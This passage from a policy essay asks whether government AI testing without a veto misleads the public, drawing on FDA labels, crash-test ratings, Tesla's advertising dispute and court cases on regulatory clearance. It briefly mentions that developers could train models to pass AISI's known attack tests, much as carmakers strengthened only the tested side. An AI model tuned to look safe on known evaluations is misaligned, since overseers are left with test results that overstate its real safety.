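| AI performs about as well as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 points |
| AI performs about as well as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 points |
| A clinician is present | No clinician | +18.4 points |
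| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 points |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 points |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No such certification | +11.1 points |
| Certification by the local hospital | No such certification | +7.8 points |

FDA approval mattered to these respondents and also raised their trust in the diagnosis. But certification by the Mayo Clinic, a famous private hospital group, mattered just as much. If people react more to a respected name than to the powers behind it, then a government institute without a veto could earn nearly as much trust as one with a veto, and so could a private tester such as METR. That would support the critics' view that the public does not distinguish between testing and control, but it would also mean that the government's name earns no more trust than other respected names.

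Performance mattered much more than either name. People choosing an AI model for everyday work usually have some idea of how well it performs, if only from using it, so an official test may have little influence on their choice.

The 11.1-point figure probably overstates the effect a government-tested label could have. Respondents compared an approved AI model with one the survey described as unapproved, and some may have been avoiding the unapproved model more than seeking the approved one. A developer that skips a government test does not have to label its product as untested.

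Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, avoided this problem by either mentioning regulatory approval or leaving it out. Their 340 participants were US patients from a volunteer registry, so they may have been more interested in medical research than most. They judged labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Four kinds of information made a clear difference, each making people between 14.1% and 19.3% more likely to trust the device: regulatory approval, high performance, oversight by a doctor or other provider, and an account of what the AI added to ordinary care. In a second experiment, where participants rated one label at a time, the same four reduced their doubts and made them more willing to use the device.

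Information about how the maker would manage the device's risks had less influence. That information varied only in whether auditing was proactive or reactive, so the result does not mean that people are indifferent to safety. It does suggest that they pay more attention to whether a regulator has approved something than to how it will be checked afterwards. The difference between AISI's light and elevated tests is also a difference in how something is checked.

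Zhu and colleagues counted clearance, approval and certification together as regulatory approval, and patients may well do the same, but the three differ in law. Most medical devices reach the American market through clearance, which depends on similarity to an older product and not on full proof of safety. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 AI devices, of which 668 came through the main clearance route and three through full approval. Only six of the 691 reported a randomised trial. The "FDA approved" AI that respondents favoured in the survey by Bracic and colleagues is therefore very rare. Patients who trust a cleared device as much as an approved one are already making a mistake much like the one that critics expect with frontier models.

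*Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval* reports a survey about AI diagnostic tools, and its findings suggest that the public considers FDA approval of them important. But the data show associations, not causes, and people can want the government to vet AI without believing that it already does.

### Reading silence in the laboratory

Under the disclosure argument described earlier, buyers should treat a missing test result as a bad one. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this reasoning in a simple game. A sender had private information and could disclose it or keep quiet, and a receiver had to act on whatever the sender disclosed.

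Senders behaved much as the theory predicts, disclosing good news and withholding bad news. But many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders stayed silent. The senders who withheld most tended to expect lenient receivers, and on average they were right. Senders therefore gained by staying silent, and the pressure that should have led all of them to disclose never fully developed.

In the worked example, where every developer with a good result publishes it, a fully sceptical reader would put the risk of a silent developer's model at 67%. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that many readers would give a lower figure. It is hard to guess how much lower, because the results come from a game with abstract information in which senders had no innocent reason for silence.

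Receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. Someone who often buys restaurant meals or second-hand cars can learn from such feedback what a seller's silence usually means. Users of AI models get much less feedback about the dangers that government institutes test for. If a model could help with a cyberattack on a stranger, its other users might never find out. The players also knew that the sender had information to disclose, whereas many people who use an AI model do not know that a government institute has produced a result, so they are unlikely to be suspicious when it is not disclosed.

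### Doctors, pharmacists and corporate buyers

Defenders could object that all this evidence concerns ordinary consumers. Companies buy much of what frontier developers sell, and they can employ people to read a system card. The nearest equivalent to these buyers in medicine is the professional who prescribes or dispenses a drug, who is trained to understand the evidence and can usually look it up.

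Professionals misread official labels too. A 2016 survey of US internists and specialists found "substantial deficits in knowledge" about FDA approval and the breakthrough designation (Brennan, *Physicians Lack Understanding of What ‘Breakthrough’ Designation Means, Study Finds*, 2016). In one question, physicians chose between a drug that the FDA had designated a breakthrough and a drug that had promising early results but had not been shown to improve survival or symptoms. *What do doctors know about FDA drug approval standards* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2016) points out that the second description is the definition of a breakthrough drug. Even so, 94% of the physicians chose the drug with the designation.

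Their preference was partly reasonable. They learned from the designation that the FDA had looked at the early results and found them encouraging, whereas the other description did not mention the FDA. A small preference for the designated drug would have been sensible. But a forced choice cannot show whether a preference is slight or strong, so the 94% is weaker evidence of how far the word misled them than it first seems.

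*Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards* reports a survey that put similar questions to pharmacists. About 91% knew that approval typically means that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms, but 83% wrongly thought that approval requires clinically significant results, statistically significant results, or both. Only 226 pharmacists, 9.6% of those approached, gave usable answers, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession. Most respondents had postgraduate training and board certification, so a lack of education is unlikely to explain the mistake.

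The question about medical devices closest to the AI debate is whether doctors know that the FDA clears most of them without full proof of safety. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled 11 studies and estimated that about 38% of health professionals gave wrong answers about the basis for classifying devices. But the results varied enormously between studies, and classifying a device by risk is different from clearing or approving it, so it is still unclear how many doctors mistake clearance for approval.

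*Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* reports a national survey in which physicians in three specialties relied prominently on FDA approval when deciding whether to use a drug or device, though most said they also consulted the scientific literature. The physicians tended not to discuss some key limits of the evidence with their patients. So an official label can influence experts who have better information, and those experts can leave out its limits when they advise others. The equivalent in a company would be a security specialist who reads AISI's caveats and then tells the board only that the government has tested the model.

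Corporate buyers are harder to mislead than doctors about how well a product works, because they can try a model on their own work before paying for it, which a doctor cannot do with a drug, and will quickly notice poor performance. They are easier to mislead about whether the model could help an outsider make a weapon, since they learn little about this from their own trials and may have only the developer's statements and the institute's name to go on. A hospital or small firm without specialist staff is in much the same position as the public. Even a buyer who understands that the test was not an approval may find the label useful, because "the government tested it" is an easy answer if a colleague or an insurer later asks why the company chose that model.

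## Crash-test ratings and the rules on what sellers may say

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has run a government test without a veto since 1978, when it set up the New Car Assessment Program. It crashes new cars and gives them one to five stars, but a bad score does not keep a car off the market. In a 2008 notice, NHTSA described the aim as helping buyers make better-informed choices and getting manufacturers to respond to the ratings. The programme's long history offers evidence on how buyers, manufacturers and advertisers treat such a test, while AI testing is too new to provide it.

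### How NHTSA awards the stars

Each rated car goes through up to four tests, according to NHTSA:

- **Frontal crash.** The car hits a fixed barrier at 35 mph, which imitates a collision with another car of the same weight.
- **Side barrier.** A moving barrier weighing 3,015 pounds hits the stationary car at 38.5 mph.
- **Side pole.** The car slides into a pole at 20 mph.
- **Rollover.** Engineers measure how top-heavy the vehicle is and check whether it tips up in a sharp manoeuvre.

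NHTSA converts the forces on the crash dummies into probabilities of injury. It weights each kind of crash by its share of real-world injuries, then divides the result by a baseline risk of 15%. Tesla's Model 3 scored 0.38 in 2018, which means an injury risk of 0.38 × 15% = 5.7%. A car gets five stars if it scores about 0.67 or less, so another five-star car could have a risk of about 10%.

These ratings are separate from the binding safety standards, which cover brakes, fuel systems and much else. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, and NHTSA does not approve a car before it goes on sale. NHTSA can order a recall if a car violates a standard or has a safety defect. Even a one-star car must therefore meet a legal minimum, while an AI model that does badly in a government test has no comparable official standard to meet.

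Buyers can also see when a car has no rating. Manufacturers have had to put the ratings on the window sticker since 2006, according to AAA's *Safety Ratings*, and the words "Not Rated" appear where NHTSA has not run a test. NHTSA also publishes its test procedures and reports. It cannot test every model, and chose 37 for the 2025 model year. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in 2005 that NHTSA favoured cars with high expected sales, a new structure or better safety equipment. NHTSA buys its test cars from dealers, so it does not need a manufacturer's permission to test them.

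### What ratings did to sales and design

The best recent estimate of the effect on sales concerns a private rating, the "Top Safety Pick" award of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that insurers founded. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, studied new-car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019. Simply comparing the sales of winners and losers would be misleading, because safer cars may sell better for many reasons. The IIHS changes its criteria almost every year, so a car with the same crash results can win in one year and lose in the next. Duong and Scott used those changes to isolate the award's effect while holding crash results constant.

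A crash-test award raised demand for a car model by about 11%, enough to lift a typical market share from 0.6% to about 0.66%. Some of that increase may come from dealers and manufacturers advertising the award. This hardly weakens the comparison with AI, since developers would advertise a government test too.

The evidence on NHTSA's own stars is less certain. Duong and Scott write that five stars raised sales by 8–9% and that the estimates were not statistically significant, but their table shows effects of roughly 12–14% and marks them as significant. They also had gaps in their data because NHTSA tests few models, so they had to assume that old ratings carried over for up to three years. The figures suggest that a government rating can move sales about as much as a private one, but they don't establish it.

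Manufacturers publish their list prices before the IIHS announces its awards, so an award has little chance to change that year's list price, although dealers could still offer smaller discounts on winning models.

The awards do seem to identify safer cars. Duong and Scott report that award winners had a 160% lower risk of a death in a two-car crash, which is impossible, since a risk cannot fall by more than 100%. The coefficient in their table implies a reduction of about 17%. If that figure is right, buyers had reason to trust the award.

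Manufacturers responded to the ratings too, in a way that should worry anyone designing AI tests. *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) describes their response to a frontal test that the IIHS introduced in 2012, in which only the driver's side of the car's front strikes the barrier. Average scores started at about 2 out of 4. Manufacturers redesigned the structure of 97 models, and by 2016 three-quarters of the cars tested earned the top mark. The IIHS suspected that manufacturers had neglected the side it was not testing, and in 2017 it added the same test for the passenger's side. Cars that took the new test averaged 2.3 on the passenger's side and 3.4 on the driver's.

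The crash test changed the design of dozens of cars even though the testers could not block sales, and defenders of AI testing hope for a similar effect. But many manufacturers strengthened mainly the part they expected someone to test. AI developers could do the same by training a model to resist the attacks that AISI is known to use, which was one of the Ada Lovelace Institute's objections.

### Too many cars at the top

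A rating scale becomes less useful when most products score near the top. Liu and colleagues note that most cars earn four or five stars from NHTSA, and few get less than three. This may be partly because of which models NHTSA chooses to test, but manufacturers have also learned to meet the thresholds. In the IIHS side-impact test, some measurements clustered just inside the cut-off for a better mark.

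NHTSA tried to fix this with stricter ratings from the 2011 model year. It added the pole test and new dummies, and average ratings fell. By late 2018, Tesla was telling NHTSA that 40% of cars had five stars. NHTSA had proposed another overhaul in 2015, but it was still stalled in 2019.

Liu and colleagues asked whether a finer scale than stars would save lives. They built a continuous safety score from crash measurements and death records, then simulated which cars people would have bought if they had seen the score. In the simulation, deaths fell by 7.4%, or about 1,850 a year in the United States. The estimate is based mainly on IIHS data and assumes that car designs stay the same, although Liu and colleagues argue that manufacturers would have to cut back on safety a great deal to cancel the gain. The result gives some support to the complaint that stars hide differences that matter to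 buyers.

### Tesla and the "lowest probability of injury"

On 7 October 2018, after the Model 3 earned five stars in every category, Tesla wrote on its blog that the car had the lowest probability of injury of any vehicle NHTSA had ever tested. Within two days, a news site had attributed Tesla's claim to the regulator. *Tesla Model 3 safest car ever tested, according to US agency* (The Driven, 2018) reported that NHTSA had given the Model 3 "top billing".

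In *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issues statement about New Car Assessment Program's highest rating*, NHTSA explained that it does not distinguish between cars with five-star ratings, so none of them is the "safest". The statement did not mention Tesla.

On 17 October NHTSA's chief counsel, Jonathan Morrison, sent a cease-and-desist letter to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. He cited the agency's *Government 5-Star Safety Ratings for Motor Vehicles Advertising and Communication Usage Guidelines*, under which advertisers should not describe a rating with words such as "safest" or "perfect", and may not compare overall scores unless the cars have the same body style and differ in weight by no more than 250 pounds. Tesla had compared the Model 3 with vehicles ranging from small cars to large SUVs. According to the Los Angeles Times (2019), Morrison added that Tesla had ignored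 the guidelines before and that this might give it an "unfair market advantage". In 2013 the company had claimed the equivalent of 5.4 stars for its Model S, although the maximum rating is five.

Tesla's deputy general counsel, Al Prescott, replied on 31 October that the statements were "neither untrue nor misleading", according to CBS News' *Feds Demanded Tesla To Stop Claiming Model 3 Safest Vehicle Ever Tested*. He argued that buyers needed help telling cars apart because so many had five stars. The Drive's *NHTSA Wants Tesla to Stop Telling Customers ‘Misleading’ Safety Information* explains that Tesla based its claim on the score of 0.38, the lowest since the current scale began.

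Tesla's arithmetic was right, but its conclusion was wrong because the frontal test imitates a crash between cars of equal weight. A low score therefore cannot establish that a Model 3 protects its occupants better than a much heavier SUV. Duong and Scott estimate that each additional 1,000 pounds in the other vehicle raises the risk of a death by about 31% of the average risk. Tesla had a better case for the narrower point that five-star cars differ in ways the rating doesn't show.

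Little seems to have come of the letter. Morrison referred the matter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the general law on deceptive advertising, but in August 2019 it was still unclear whether either agency was pursuing it. On 3 July, Tesla repeated the claim in *Model 3 earns 5-Star Safety Rating from Euro NCAP* (2019) and added that it had engineered the Model 3 to be "the safest car ever built". The public learned of the letter only that August, when the legal transparency group PlainSite published documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Another 450 pages stayed secret at Tesla's request.

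NHTSA could have imposed stronger sanctions. Its current guidelines allow it to put a "Buyer Alert" beside a car's ratings, issue a press release about the violation, remove the ratings in egregious cases, or refer knowing misstatements to the Justice Department. David Friedman, a former acting head of NHTSA, said in Consumer Reports' *Government documents show failures by Tesla, while NHTSA must do more* that the agency could take the ratings down. Doing so would have punished the company but also deprived buyers of accurate information about a car that had done very well in the tests.

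Tesla still makes finer comparisons than star ratings allow. Its *Engineered for Safety* gives the Model Y's rollover risk as 7.9%, "one of the lowest ever recorded for an SUV by NHTSA". This claim is easier to defend, because NHTSA accepts comparisons of rollover ratings between vehicles of any weight.

An AI developer could turn an official result into a ranking in the same way. GPT-5.5 had a perfect score on AISI's test for out-of-scope supply-chain attacks, so OpenAI could truthfully advertise it as better than GPT-6 Astra on that test. But the older model may have been worse at hacking, in which case its perfect score is weak evidence that it was willing to stay within bounds. A rule like the 250-pound rule would let developers compare results only between models of similar ability that were given the same test under the same conditions.

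### Bans on implied approval

NHTSA's guidelines govern how advertisers describe a rating. Other American rules address false credibility more directly by forbidding sellers from presenting an official review as an endorsement. The table compares four of these rules. It lists the fines set in the original statutes, but inflation adjustments have since raised the civil fines.

| Product and rule | What officials can block | What a seller may not claim | Main penalties |
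|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared medical devices: 21 CFR 807.97 | Sale of a device that needs clearance and has not received it | That clearance amounts to official approval | Seizure, injunction, civil fines of up to $15,000 per violation, prosecution |
| Securities: section 23 of the Securities Act of 1933 | A public offering with misleading disclosures | That the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved the security or judged its merits | For wilful violations, up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine |
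| Tobacco: 21 U.S.C. 331(tt) | Sale of a new product that the FDA has not authorised | That the FDA approves or endorses the product, or that its regulation makes the product safer | Civil fines of up to $15,000 per violation, prosecution |
| Pesticides: 40 CFR 156.10 | Sale of an unregistered pesticide | That a federal agency recommends or endorses it | Orders to stop sales, civil fines; for a producer's knowing violations, up to a year in prison and a $50,000 fine |

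In every row of the table, officials can block at least some sales, yet the law still forbids sellers to claim the officials' endorsement. The case for a similar rule is stronger where the testers cannot block anything. If a company may not market a medical device as officially approved when the FDA could have kept it off the market, it is hard to see why a developer should be freer to claim approval for an AI model that CAISI could not have stopped.

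Under the device rule, clearance "does not in any way denote official approval of the device". Any representation that creates an impression of approval is misbranding, which is illegal, so a company can break the rule without using the word "approved". The FDA has cited the rule in warning letters to device makers, and it usually uses such letters to ask for a correction before going further.

Securities law adds a compulsory statement to the ban. A prospectus, the document that describes an investment to buyers, must state that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the securities, and that any claim to the contrary is a criminal offence. The closest equivalent for AI would be to require every system card that mentions AISI or CAISI to state that the institute did not approve the model and could not have stopped its release. The research on supplement labels gives reason to doubt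 that many readers would take this in. The ban avoids this problem because it removes the misleading claim, so readers don't have to correct for it.

The tobacco rule comes closest to the critics' argument. When Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009, it feared that the agency's involvement would make cigarettes look safer. It found that consumers were likely to be misled if manufacturers mentioned FDA approval, inspection or compliance, and it banned express or implied claims that a product is less harmful because the FDA regulates it.

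Tobacco companies challenged the provision on free speech grounds. A district court agreed, but the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld the ban in *Discount Tobacco City & Lottery v. United States* (2012). A similar rule for AI might meet more resistance, because cigarette marketing has a long history of deceptive health claims and a court might see more value in letting a developer describe a government test accurately. A rule that allowed factual descriptions but prohibited suggestions of approval would be easier to defend than a ban on mentioning the test.

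The Environmental Protection Agency reviews a pesticide's label before it registers the product, so it can remove a claim before anyone reads it. Its regulations also treat the words "safe" and "harmless" as misleading on a label, even with the qualification "when used as directed". AISI and CAISI could introduce a similar review without new legislation by requiring developers, in their access agreements, to show them any public statement about their tests in advance. But a developer could refuse to sign, and an institute that had approved the wording might seem to have endorsed it.

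### Ordinary advertising law

A developer that misleads customers about a government test may already be breaking the law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in almost every industry. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their decisions. Misleading a significant minority of them is enough. If a quarter of a developer's customers took "tested by CAISI" to mean that CAISI could have stopped the release, the FTC could argue that the claim was deceptive.

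Such a case would be difficult. The FTC would need evidence of how customers read the statement, and nobody appears to have collected any for frontier AI. It would also have to show that the test influenced their choice. A developer could reply that it described the test as voluntary and never claimed approval, as OpenAI could say of its September 2025 blog post. A company that loses its first Section 5 case usually receives an order to stop rather than a fine.

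General law works better against outright lies than against exaggeration. In October 2018, the month of NHTSA's letter to Tesla, the SEC used the ordinary rules on fraud and registration to obtain an emergency court order against Blockvest, a company that had falsely claimed SEC approval for a planned sale of digital tokens. Claims about AI testing are more likely to resemble Tesla's, which exaggerated a genuine result.

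British consumer law is more specific. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans traders from falsely claiming that a public body has approved or endorsed a product, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. A developer that called its model "AISI-approved" would run a serious risk of a fine. If AISI had tested the model, the developer could truthfully say so, and the authority would have to argue that the statement's wording or omissions misled consumers. The ban also protects only consumers, and many of the most important customers are businesses.

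### What would carry over to AI

A fixed scale would be the hardest part of the crash-test programme to copy. NHTSA can combine the results of different crash tests because each gives a probability of injury, and accident records show how often each kind of crash hurts people. AI testers have no comparable record of how often a model that passes most expert hacking exercises leads to real damage, so they would have to guess how much weight to give cyber, biological and autonomy tests in a star rating. Separate results for each danger would be less misleading, though buyers would find them harder to use.

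Any rating scale for AI would also go out of date quickly. NHTSA's ratings took years to bunch at the top, but AI models went from failing all of AISI's expert-level cyber exercises to passing most of them within about a year. High scores on those exercises mean a model is more dangerous, so an official label would have to make clear whether it measured the model's capabilities or the strength of its safeguards.

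Routine publication is more practical. Unlike NHTSA, AI testers will always have to withhold some findings for security reasons, but they could publish each test's date, model version and depth, and whether the safeguards were on. An official list of these facts would also show the public which models nobody had tested, as "Not Rated" does on a car's window sticker.

Retesting matters more for AI than for cars. A developer can alter a model's safeguards overnight for every customer without changing its name, so an accurate label may be out of date within hours. A car's build date is fixed, so a rating can be tied to it. NHTSA requires a manufacturer that changes a rated car during the model year to say that the revised rating applies only to cars built after the change. The agency now does the same in its own announcements. When the 2026 Tesla Model Y passed new tests of driver-assistance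 technology, NHTSA limited the result to cars manufactured on or after 12 November 2025.

NHTSA also lets manufacturers apply one car's rating to its "corporate twins", vehicles the manufacturer has identified as equivalent. A similar rule would be risky for AI because a test of Mythos 5's safeguards, for example, could not replace a test of Fable 5's, which are stricter.

A ban on implying approval would be the easiest part to adopt, since it requires neither an agreed scale nor the disclosure of secrets. It would not cover everyone who describes a product as government-tested. The Driven was free to attribute Tesla's claim to NHTSA, and officials can praise products themselves. Under NHTSA's guidelines, advertisers should not quote its administrator, but when the Model Y passed the new tests, the administrator himself said that it "sets a high bar for the industry".

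Enforcement would be the weak point. NHTSA did not persuade Tesla to withdraw its claim, even though the agency can buy any car it wants to test and Tesla could not punish it by withholding the next model. AISI and CAISI depend on developers for early access, so they would have more reason to hesitate. It would be safer to have the FTC and the Competition and Markets Authority enforce the rules, because they can review a developer's advertising without its cooperation.

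## How courts read regulatory clearance

If an officially reviewed product injures someone, the review can help the seller in American courts in one of three ways. It can bar the injured person's claim, create a presumption in the seller's favour that the injured person must overcome, or serve as evidence for the jury that the seller took care.

Most injury claims rest on state law. The claimant usually argues that the product's design was defective, its warnings were inadequate, or the company was careless. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, gives the general rule on official standards in section 4 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). A product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks that requirement was meant to reduce. Compliance counts in the seller's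 favour, but a jury may still find the product defective, because safety rules usually set only a minimum. The Restatement is not law, but most states take this approach.

### Why approval bars claims and clearance does not

Congress can override state law, which lawyers call preemption, and this sometimes stops injured people from suing. Under the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, a state may not impose a safety "requirement" on a medical device that differs from the federal requirements or adds to them. The duties that people enforce by suing under state law can count as state requirements. A claim's survival therefore depends largely on whether the federal review imposed any requirement that the claim would change or add to.

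In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a device that had received only clearance. Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed, and she blamed a defective wire. The FDA had let Medtronic sell the wire because it found the wire substantially equivalent to older products. It had also told the company not to treat this finding as an endorsement of the wire's safety.

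The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let the design claim go ahead, though it split five to four over some of Lohr's other claims. The FDA had not required any particular design, so a jury that faulted the design would not contradict the agency. The Court described the clearance process as "focused on equivalence, not safety" and thought it gave the public little protection.

Twelve years later, in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a device with full approval. A balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during an operation. The Court ruled eight to one that he could not sue over the catheter's design or label. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.*, the ruling bars claims about design, testing, manufacture, labelling and sale that would add to or differ from the federal requirements. A patient can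 still sue if the manufacturer broke those requirements.

Approval involved a much deeper review than clearance. The U.S. Department of Justice told the Court in *Riegel* that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for approval. Clearance took about 20 hours, according to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The same court put manufacturers' costs at $111,000 to $828,000 per device for approval and $50 to $2,000 for clearance. These figures are old, but they give an idea of the gap the justices had in mind.

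The depth of the FDA's review helped bar Riegel's claim because it allowed the agency to make a safety decision that bound the manufacturer. The FDA judged whether the catheter was safe and effective, and it could have refused approval. Once it approved the catheter, Medtronic had to make it almost exactly as the application described. Hours of work alone would not have barred the claim, because a study of the same length that ended without a decision would have given Medtronic nothing to obey.

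Justice Scalia, who wrote the Court's opinion, also argued that juries are badly placed to second-guess such a decision. Jurors see the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, while the FDA has to weigh both. Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, replied that Congress had passed the 1976 law to protect patients from dangerous devices, and that it was hard to believe Congress had meant to take away their right to compensation. The ruling affects few devices. In 2005 the FDA approved 32 and cleared 3,148.

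Lawyers who defend device makers think *Lohr* is out of date. Bexis (2017), on a blog about drug and device law, doubts that the Court's description of clearance fits the modern process, even if it was true in the 1980s. vLex's *Can What The Supreme Court Said About Device Clearance In Lohr* argues that the case concerned a temporary procedure, under which a company had to notify the FDA but did not need its permission. The FDA now decides whether a company may market a device.

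This is a reasonable argument for giving modern clearance more weight, but it would not help an AI developer. The notice procedure that vLex describes is closer to access-only testing than modern clearance is, and the Court gave it almost no weight. If clearance deserves more weight today, it is because an agency now makes a decision, and AISI and CAISI make no such decision.

### Pesticides and the meaning of registration

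Pesticide law once had an official review without a veto. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act of 1947, manufacturers had to register their products with the Secretary of Agriculture, who could not refuse. Congress strengthened the law in 1972, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) now reviews each pesticide and its label. It may register a product only if it finds that the label contains the necessary warnings.

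A surviving clause from the older system provides that registration is never "a defense for the commission of any offense" under the Act, although it is prima facie evidence of compliance, meaning evidence that holds unless someone rebuts it. The clause made obvious sense in 1947, when the government could not refuse to register a product. Its meaning is harder to settle now that registration follows a serious review.

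The Supreme Court first considered how registration affects injury claims in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005). The EPA had registered a weedkiller without checking whether it worked as the label claimed. Texas peanut farmers said that it had stunted their crops in certain soils and that the label should have warned them. The Act forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Court held that the farmers could still sue if state law demanded no more than the Act's own ban on false or inadequate labels, and sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether it demanded more.

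In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court gave a registered pesticide much stronger protection. John Durnell had used Roundup, a weedkiller based on the chemical glyphosate, for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. On 25 June 2026 the justices reversed that result, seven to two. *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* (Hjelmaas) explains that the ruling settled a disagreement among lower courts.

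Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion goes step by step:

1. The EPA has repeatedly concluded that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer, and it approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning.
2. Monsanto must use the approved label until the EPA approves or requires a different one.
3. Durnell's claim would have required a cancer warning, which is an addition to the federal requirement.
4. The Act therefore bars the claim, just as the device law barred Riegel's.

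The majority distinguished *Bates* because that case was about whether a product worked, which the EPA had not reviewed, while Durnell's was about safety, which the EPA had reviewed. The majority read the "no defense" clause as covering only the EPA's own enforcement actions, and called the clause a vestige of the years when registration was essentially automatic.

Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, answered that an approved label can still break the law. She cited a Monsanto Roundup product whose label the EPA approved in 1999. The agency later found that the product could leak or spray onto people who followed the directions, and fined Monsanto for selling a misbranded pesticide. She argued that approval should not protect the company from a customer who enforces the same duty under state law, since it did not protect the company from the EPA.

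Her example is a strong argument against treating approval as proof that a label is adequate. The majority relies more on *Riegel*, where the Court let an FDA approval bar claims even though the agency could later withdraw it. The result is harsh if the agency is wrong. A federal appeals court had thrown out the EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate, but the label without a cancer warning still protected Monsanto because the company had to use it.

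The majority also wrote that Monsanto was relying on the EPA's specific determination that the label did not need a cancer warning, not on the "mere fact" of registration. A developer that says only "CAISI tested our model" is relying on the mere fact of a review.

### What jurors may hear

When a claim can go ahead, the seller may still want the jury to know about the official review. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 403, a federal judge may exclude relevant evidence if the risk that it will mislead jurors, confuse them or waste their time substantially outweighs its value. Judges have disagreed about how the rule applies to device clearance.

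Donna Cisson sued C. R. Bard over a surgical mesh it sold for pelvic repair. The trial judge barred Bard from telling the jury that the FDA had cleared the mesh, and the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld his decision in *Cisson v. C. R. Bard* (2016). Clearance showed little about the mesh's safety, because the FDA had compared the mesh with an older product, but jurors might have taken clearance as a finding that the mesh was safe. To correct that impression, Cisson's lawyers would have had to explain the weaknesses of the clearance process, and Bard would have had to defend it, which would have amounted to a second trial about the FDA. The same court followed this reasoning in *Huskey v. Ethicon* (2017), another mesh case.

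A federal judge in Arizona, David Campbell, took the opposite view in litigation over Bard's blood clot filters, which doctors implant in the inferior vena cava, the large vein that returns blood from the lower body to the heart. Sherr-Una Booker's filter broke, and fragments of it moved through her body. Campbell let the jury in her case hear about clearance because many of the disputed events had taken place during Bard's dealings with the FDA and would have been hard to follow without that background. He also thought clearance was relevant to whether Bard had acted reasonably and whether it deserved punishment. If jurors seemed likely to mistake clearance for a finding of safety, he could instruct them on the difference.

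The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld Booker's verdict in 2020, agreeing that clearance did not bar her claim. It did not have to decide whether Campbell had been right to admit the evidence, because Bard brought the appeal and had wanted the jury to hear it. The decision is therefore good authority on preemption, but it offers little guidance on what juries should hear.

| Case | Product | Did jurors hear about clearance? | Verdict |
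|---|---|---|---|
| *Cisson v. C. R. Bard* | Pelvic mesh | No | $250,000 in compensation and $1.75 million in punitive damages |
| *Huskey v. Ethicon* | Mesh sling for incontinence | No | $3.27 million |
| *Booker v. C. R. Bard* | Vein filter | Yes | $1.6 million in compensation, after a reduction for another party's share of fault, and $2 million in punitive damages |
| *Jones v. C. R. Bard* | Vein filter | Yes | For Bard |
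| *Hyde v. C. R. Bard* | Vein filter | Yes | For Bard |

These verdicts do not show that clearance evidence helps sellers. Bard won two of the three filter trials, but the trials involved different injuries, products and claims, and nobody randomly assigned the evidence. *Booker* does show that a jury can hear about clearance and still punish the company. Cisson's and Booker's cases were both under Georgia law, so differences in state law do not explain why the two trial judges disagreed.

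If the judge admits the evidence, some jurors will probably overrate it, as many doctors and members of the public overrate official labels. If the judge excludes it, jurors have to guess what the FDA did, and may assume that it approved the device or never reviewed it. An instruction from the judge is a better remedy than a disclaimer on a packet, because jurors have to listen to it and both sides' lawyers can argue about what it means.

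### Presumptions in the seller's favour

A rebuttable presumption is stronger than ordinary evidence but doesn't bar the claim. The court assumes that the product was sound or that the seller took care, and the claimant loses unless they present enough evidence to overcome that assumption.

Texas has one of the clearest statutes, section 82.008 of its Civil Practice and Remedies Code. A manufacturer gets the presumption if its product complied with a mandatory federal safety standard that governed the risk that caused the harm, or if a federal agency approved or licensed the product after full consideration of its risks and benefits. Both routes require the government to have made a real decision about safety. The claimant can overcome the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government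 or misrepresented it.

Indiana's presumption is broader, covering products that complied with government codes, standards, regulations or specifications. In *Kaiser v. Johnson & Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit held that device clearance did not entitle Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson company, to the presumption, because clearance concerns equivalence and does not amount to compliance with a safety standard. Barbara Kaiser had suffered severe complications from Ethicon's pelvic mesh, which the company began selling in 2005 but did not get cleared until 2008. She kept her award of $10 million in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge had reduced from $25 million.

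A court that reads a statute this way will ask what standard an agency applied when it examined a seller's product, and will not give the seller the presumption just because the examination took place.

### Where a tested AI model would stand

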